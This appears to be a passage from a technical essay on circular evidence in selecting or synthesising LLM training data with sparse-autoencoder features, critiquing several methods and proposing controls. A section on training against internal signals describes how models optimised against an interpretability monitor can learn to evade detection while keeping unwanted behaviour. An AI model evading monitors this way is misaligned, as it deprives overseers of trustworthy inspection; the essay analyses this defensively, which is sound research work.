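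With features from another model's SAE (Llama's), SAERL's curriculum scored 50.4, almost the same as the hidden-state curriculum. If the only available SAE comes from a different model family, a developer may do just as well using hidden states instead.

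## Where feature-guided selection becomes circular

Selection is circular when the features, model or labels used to choose the data are also used to show that the choice was good. The selected examples may well be better than the rest, but the evidence would look much the same if they weren't. Selection can become circular in five ways, and a test that rules out one often doesn't rule out the others.

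### Skills that the dictionary lacks

Suppose we have to select 50 examples from a pool that has 80 examples of skill A and 20 of skill B. The dictionary has a feature for A but none for B. If the selector ranks examples by activation, every A example gets a positive score and every B example gets zero, so all 50 selected examples are of skill A.

| Subset | Skill A | Skill B | Features covered |
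|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 by activation | 50 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| Random 50, on average | 40 | 10 | 1 of 1 |

The selector leaves B out completely, and a coverage score doesn't show this because both subsets cover the only feature. If the model is already good at A and poor at B, the selector has discarded the examples the model needed most.

SAE training makes this kind of gap likely. The SAE learns features that reduce reconstruction error, which favours concepts that are common or strong in the activations. A skill that the model has barely learned may have little effect on those activations.

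The choice of activations for training the SAE also matters, because it can make features easier to label but the dictionary less complete. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which keeps adding the activation least like those already chosen. In a 5-million-token sample from Gemma-2-2B, the activation vectors chosen by farthest-point sampling were 29 per cent longer on average than those in the full stream. SAEs trained on such samples usually reconstructed activations less accurately than those trained on random samples, but in 79 per cent of matched comparisons, automatically written descriptions of their features better predicted when the features would be active.

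A selector can also discard a feature that the dictionary contains. IRDS ignores features that are active on fewer than 1 per cent of its 40,309 problems, or about 403. A topic with 300 problems could therefore have its own feature and still not influence the feature coordinates. The gradient coordinates might capture these problems, which is a good reason to include those coordinates.

Li and colleagues checked for one symptom of this problem in IRDS. If the SAE reconstructed the top-ranked problems better than the others, the ranking might reflect what the dictionary captures. On Qwen3-4B, the average error was 0.1387 for 200 problems from the top of the ranking and 0.1394 for 200 from the bottom, so the SAE appears to reconstruct both groups about equally well on average. But average error doesn't measure the importance of what is lost, which could be a detail of wording in one problem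 and the decisive idea in another.

A more direct test is to label part of the pool by skill without using the SAE, count how many examples of each skill the selector chooses, and evaluate the trained model on every skill. In the example above, the count for B would reveal the problem before any training.

### Success measured with the selecting features

IGDS selects the examples that most strongly activate a feature linked to task performance. To confirm that the feature matters, Shi and colleagues measured it again after training. They compared the activation of feature 11575 in layer 14 across the training set in the base Gemma-2-2B and in the models trained on each method's subset. The IGDS model had the highest median activation and the best mathematics score, 37.8. The other models ranked in nearly the same order by activation as by score. Shi and colleagues conclude that the feature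 plays a causal role in solving the problems.

The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion. IGDS trained its model on the examples that activate this feature most, so high activation afterwards is unsurprising whatever the feature does. The feature also grew in models trained on random examples and on examples chosen by IFD, so training on mathematics seems to strengthen it however the examples are chosen. Training could raise both the activation and the score without the activation causing the improvement.

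The order of the random, ZIP and IFD subsets in the ranking is also probably noise, since the models trained on them scored 29.2, 29.4 and 30.0, a range of four problems in 500. That leaves three distinct levels of performance among the selection methods, and the comparison covers only one feature in one model on one task.

An existing ablation could provide a better test. When Shi and colleagues drew the candidate features at random, the score fell to 29.2. If the features that guided that selection also grew during training, growth would result from the selection and wouldn't show that a feature is useful. Shi and colleagues don't report whether those features grew.

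IRDS has a similar problem in one of its secondary comparisons. Li and colleagues used other methods, such as clustering, to select subsets from the same feature coordinates, then scored every subset by its log-determinant on those coordinates. IRDS comes first on all three models, as expected, since it is built to maximise a log-determinant. Of the competing subsets, they report accuracy only for the random one.

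| Model | IRDS's lead over random in log-determinant | IRDS's lead over random in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.8 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.3 | 0.5 |

The model with the largest lead in log-determinant has the smallest lead in accuracy. The log-determinants aren't strictly comparable across models, because each model has its own coordinates, and three models are too few to establish a trend. But these results give no evidence that a higher log-determinant leads to a better model.

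FAC Synthesis uses a single SAE to identify missing features, filter the generated examples and measure the resulting coverage. Filtering examples by an imperfect measure inflates their scores on that measure. Suppose a candidate's activation is the sum of two independent parts, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One part reflects how clearly the candidate expresses the concept, and the other reflects an irrelevant quirk of wording. If the method keeps the best of ten candidates, the selected example's activation averages 2.18, but the concept contributes only 1.09. A second SAE that responds to the same concept but to unrelated quirks would give the selected example an average activation of 1.09.

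Li and colleagues also tested FAC Synthesis on separate benchmarks, so only the coverage figures have this weakness. Their results for different thresholds fit the idea that weak activations are often spurious. Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 barely changed the number of missing features but improved the toxicity score.

### Outside labels that reach the selector through the features

When a method combines internal and external signals, its results can be wrongly credited to the internal ones alone. IGDS ranks candidate features by how much they improve the score on labelled task examples, so its choice of feature uses information that the competing selectors (low loss, IFD and ZIP) don't receive. This makes the comparison uneven, although test answers didn't leak into training, since Shi and colleagues used separate data to identify features, select examples and test the models. A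 fairer comparison would let a simpler selector use the same labelled examples, for instance to choose between ranking by loss, by length and by shared keywords.

Testing many features also makes it more likely that a useless one will look helpful by chance. Suppose 300 features have no real effect, and a developer tests each on 100 problems. If amplifying a feature changes the outcome on 16 problems, with improvements and failures equally likely, the standard error is 4 points. The best of the 300 would then appear to add more than 11 points. Gemma's mathematics feature added 12, but it also ranked first with three different datasets, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. Shi and colleagues report no such check for the much smaller gains on Llama and Qwen.

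In FAC Synthesis, the outside information comes from GPT-4o mini, which judges whether each feature is relevant to the task. Targeting features at random lowered the toxicity score by twelve points, so these judgements may account for much of the gain. The main experiments lack a useful control, which would be to prompt GPT-4o mini for a list of toxic topics and generate the same number of examples from that list without an SAE.

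IRDS is more open about its external signal, the verifier's results. The difficulty is in working out what the features add.

### What IRDS's label-shuffle test shows

Shuffling the verifier's results among the problems changed the leading directions of the coverage metric $M$ and made its largest eigenvalue collapse. Li and colleagues present this as a falsification check that IRDS passes.

A small example shows why the collapse happens. Half of the problems are about divisors and half are about geometry, and both topics vary equally. The model solves each divisor problem once in eight attempts and each geometry problem four times in eight. The table gives the two weights, rescaled to average 1, and the ratio that $M$ assigns to each topic, ignoring the constant $\rho$.

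| Topic | Difficulty | Trainability | Ratio | Expected ratio after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisors | 1.42 | 0.78 | 1.82 | 1 |
| Geometry | 0.58 | 1.22 | 0.47 | 1 |

After shuffling, both topics have the same mix of results on average, so neither stands out. In general, when the weights are unrelated to the features, the two weighted covariances $\Sigma_d$ and $\Sigma_r$ both approach the ordinary covariance $\Sigma$, and

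$$M \approx (\Sigma + \rho I)^{-1/2}\,(\Sigma + \rho I)\,(\Sigma + \rho I)^{-1/2} = I$$

The identity matrix has no leading directions, so any that appear after shuffling are due to chance.

The test therefore confirms that the metric depends on the verifier's labels, and that in the real data the feature groups are related to which problems the model fails. It doesn't show that the SAE is necessary. If we renamed "divisors" and "geometry" in the table to "long problems" and "short problems", every number would stay the same, so a metric based on text length would pass too. The test also can't show that the metric improves training, because Li and colleagues don't report training a model on a subset chosen with shuffled labels.

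To measure what the features add, a developer could instead shuffle the features among problems with the same number of successes, moving the gradient coordinates along with them. The weights depend only on the number of successes, so $M$ would not change. The greedy procedure would choose the same coordinates with the same success counts, but those coordinates would now belong to other problems. The result is in effect a random subset with the same pass rates as the IRDS subset. If a model trained on it did as well as one trained on the original, the features would not have helped find useful content.

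### Drifting features and repeated selection

Features can drift during training, so they can go out of date just as pass rates can. In the toy example from the beginning, the token "triangle" had a score of 2.7 for "Python code", just below the JumpReLU threshold of 3. If training made the activation vector 20 per cent longer without changing its direction, the score would rise to 3.24. The selector would then count Python code as present even though the model had learned nothing about it.

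Evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that drift is modest. In the SAEPO experiments, the most frequently active features stayed nearly the same. Li and colleagues measured how their metric's directions affected the model's output before and after training. The largest change in any effect was 0.031, while the strongest effect was 2.50.

However, that check may have had little chance of failing. The IRDS SAE encodes activations from the final layer. If Li and colleagues also added the directions there, only the last normalisation step and the output matrix could alter the effects, and LoRA training usually leaves both unchanged. It would be better to encode the same problems before and after training and compare feature strengths and reconstruction error. Fine-tuning a base model probably causes more drift than a short LoRA run, and the growth of feature 11575 in every kind of IGDS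 comparison is one example.

Recomputing the scores during training keeps them current but can amplify an early bias. Suppose two equally useful skills each make up half of the selected data at first, but one has a slightly stronger feature. Each round of training strengthens that feature, and the next selection multiplies the odds in favour of that skill by 1.5. The skill's share rises from 50 per cent to 60, 69, 77 and 84 per cent over four rounds, without any new evidence that it is useful.

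This risk is greatest for selectors that favour strong activation. The translation method from Wu and colleagues favours weak activation, so examples should drop out once training has strengthened their features. It could still keep selecting garbled examples that never activate the features, which is why its quality filter matters. Updating the verifier weights would restrain IRDS similarly, because problems the model has mastered would lose weight. A developer can detect amplification by labelling the examples by topic without the SAE, tracking each topic's share from round to round, and comparing the final model with one trained on a fixed subset.

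### When a feature is both a training signal and evidence

Suppose a developer uses a feature for bold type to stop a model from overusing bold, and after training the feature is rarely active. The model may have stopped emphasising words, or it may have switched to capitals or to another markup language that the feature doesn't detect. The developer can find out which by searching the model's text, but not from the feature's activation. A low activation would have been better evidence of little emphasis before training, because nothing had pushed the model to lower it.

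The amount of pressure depends on how training uses the feature. If a developer selects examples before SFT or DPO, the responses are fixed, so training can't sample different wordings and reinforce those that lower the feature score. In reinforcement learning with a feature score in the reward, the model generates new responses throughout training, and any response with a better score gets a higher reward. If the score comes from the model's own changing activations instead of a frozen copy, training can also improve the score by changing how the model represents the same text.

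Bhalla and colleagues saw this kind of loss with their dense refusal direction. After they used it to steer the chosen responses during DPO, it had less effect on the model. Part of the loss remained when they computed a new direction from the trained model, so an outdated direction doesn't fully explain it.

Adding the direction on the rejected responses instead preserved more of its effect. The damage depends on the method, and a developer can't assume that a direction still works as it did before training. This experiment steered the model with a dense direction, so it is only indirect evidence about SAE features used to select data.

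### The debate over training on internal signals

People have disagreed since at least 2025 about whether developers should train on such signals at all. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes about AI, argued in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train on a model's outputs and never on the tools they use to inspect how it produced them. On this view, an inspection tool is valuable because training hasn't optimised the model to satisfy it. Models trained against a monitor can sometimes learn to avoid detection while keeping the unwanted behaviour.

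There are two further arguments against training on internal signals. A developer who relies on a damaged tool gets no warning from it, so the loss may go unnoticed until the behaviour causes harm. The damage may also spread to related features, because they share directions, so fixing one problem might make the tool less useful for detecting many others. If a text search or an edit to the data would fix that one problem, critics can reasonably ask why the developer needs to train on internal signals.

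Bhalla and colleagues, on the other side, argue that ordinary post-training isn't a safe default, since it compresses many wishes into a single reward and gives developers little idea of what the model learns from the data. More data or compute doesn't reliably fix this and can make it worse. The unsafe compliance they found in Dolci came from a standard preference dataset, with no internal signal involved. Inspecting the features would have let a developer act on the problem before training.

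They also have an answer to the objection about evasion, at least for activation steering. Temporarily adding an unwanted concept to the model's activations doesn't reward the model for hiding that concept, whereas penalising a feature until it stops activating does. The general problem also arises outside interpretability, since a judge model that supplies rewards becomes a poor independent test of the trained model, but few developers would stop using judge models for that reason.

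The disagreement is partly about how else a developer can check the model. If the developer uses the same feature to correct a behaviour and to check that the correction worked, the critics are right. If the developer also has good behavioural tests and other internal measurements, losing one feature as evidence may be acceptable. I find the objection weakest for selecting fixed examples before training and strongest for rewards based on live activations, where the model gets repeated opportunities to satisfy the measurement without changing its behaviour.

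### Safeguards and their limits

Testing behaviour on held-out data is the most useful safeguard, provided that the developer defines the behaviour without the SAE. When Bhalla and colleagues used a dense direction to make a model more playful, a judge model rated its responses, so the measurement didn't rely on the direction. Such tests can reveal that a model lacks a skill, or that its features changed but its behaviour didn't. They can't show whether the features or outside labels caused an improvement, because the improvement is real either way.

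A benchmark can also stop being fully held out. Li and colleagues monitored MATH500 scores while training the IRDS models and then included the benchmark in the final results. Training ran for a fixed two epochs, so the monitoring probably caused little bias, but the other five benchmarks provide cleaner evidence.

Training a second SAE with a different random seed can reveal features that depend on chance in one training run, but a mismatch is hard to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it converge to the same features as the data grows. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that only one set of features is best. In practice, SAEs with different seeds often learn different features. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Lan and colleagues, which found that the spaces spanned by the features are nevertheless similar,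 even across models. It therefore makes more sense to compare the selected examples, or groups of features, than to match individual features.

An SAE on another layer is a more independent check than one trained with another seed, since it uses different activations. Neither helps with a skill that the model doesn't represent anywhere.

Dense and length-matched controls are the best way to establish what the SAE contributes, but each control must use the same outside labels as the method it is compared with. If a dense selector lacked the verifier's results that IRDS uses, any difference between the two could come from those labels rather than the SAE.

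Transfer to another model can show that the data is useful beyond the model whose features were used to select it or guide its synthesis. The toxicity data from FAC Synthesis transferred to Mistral and Qwen2. But good transfer also weakens the claim that a model's own features identify what that particular model needs.

The FAC Synthesis experiments with different generators illustrate why independence matters. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on the generated data, examples written by Llama gave results 1.85 to 4.22 points better than examples written by GPT-4o mini across all five sampling temperatures. They attribute this to the generator matching the trained model. But Llama's activations also determined which examples passed the filter, so the difference may instead arise because the filter works better on Llama's own writing.

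Refreshing the scores helps when the model has changed, and it is safest when the new scores include new external evidence, such as verifier results. If a developer refreshes only the feature scores, it makes sense to reserve a fixed share of each round for random examples so that no topic disappears.

Developers can also reserve some features for auditing and never use them in selection or training. But features overlap, so training that changes one feature can also change a reserved one. For example, if two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7 and training lowers the activation by 2 along one of them, the score for the other falls by 1.4. Similarly, in the formatting experiments on Dolci, correcting one habit often reduced the others. Developers should therefore reserve whole groups of related features, and choose them before selecting any data.

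Even reserved features become less reliable for auditing when a developer uses them repeatedly. Suppose an audit wrongly passes a bad model one time in ten, and a developer tries up to 20 selection rules that each produce a bad model, stopping when one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that a bad model gets through is 88 per cent ($1 - 0.9^{20}$). Choosing rules by their audit results makes the audit another selection signal, even though the reserved features never entered the training loss.
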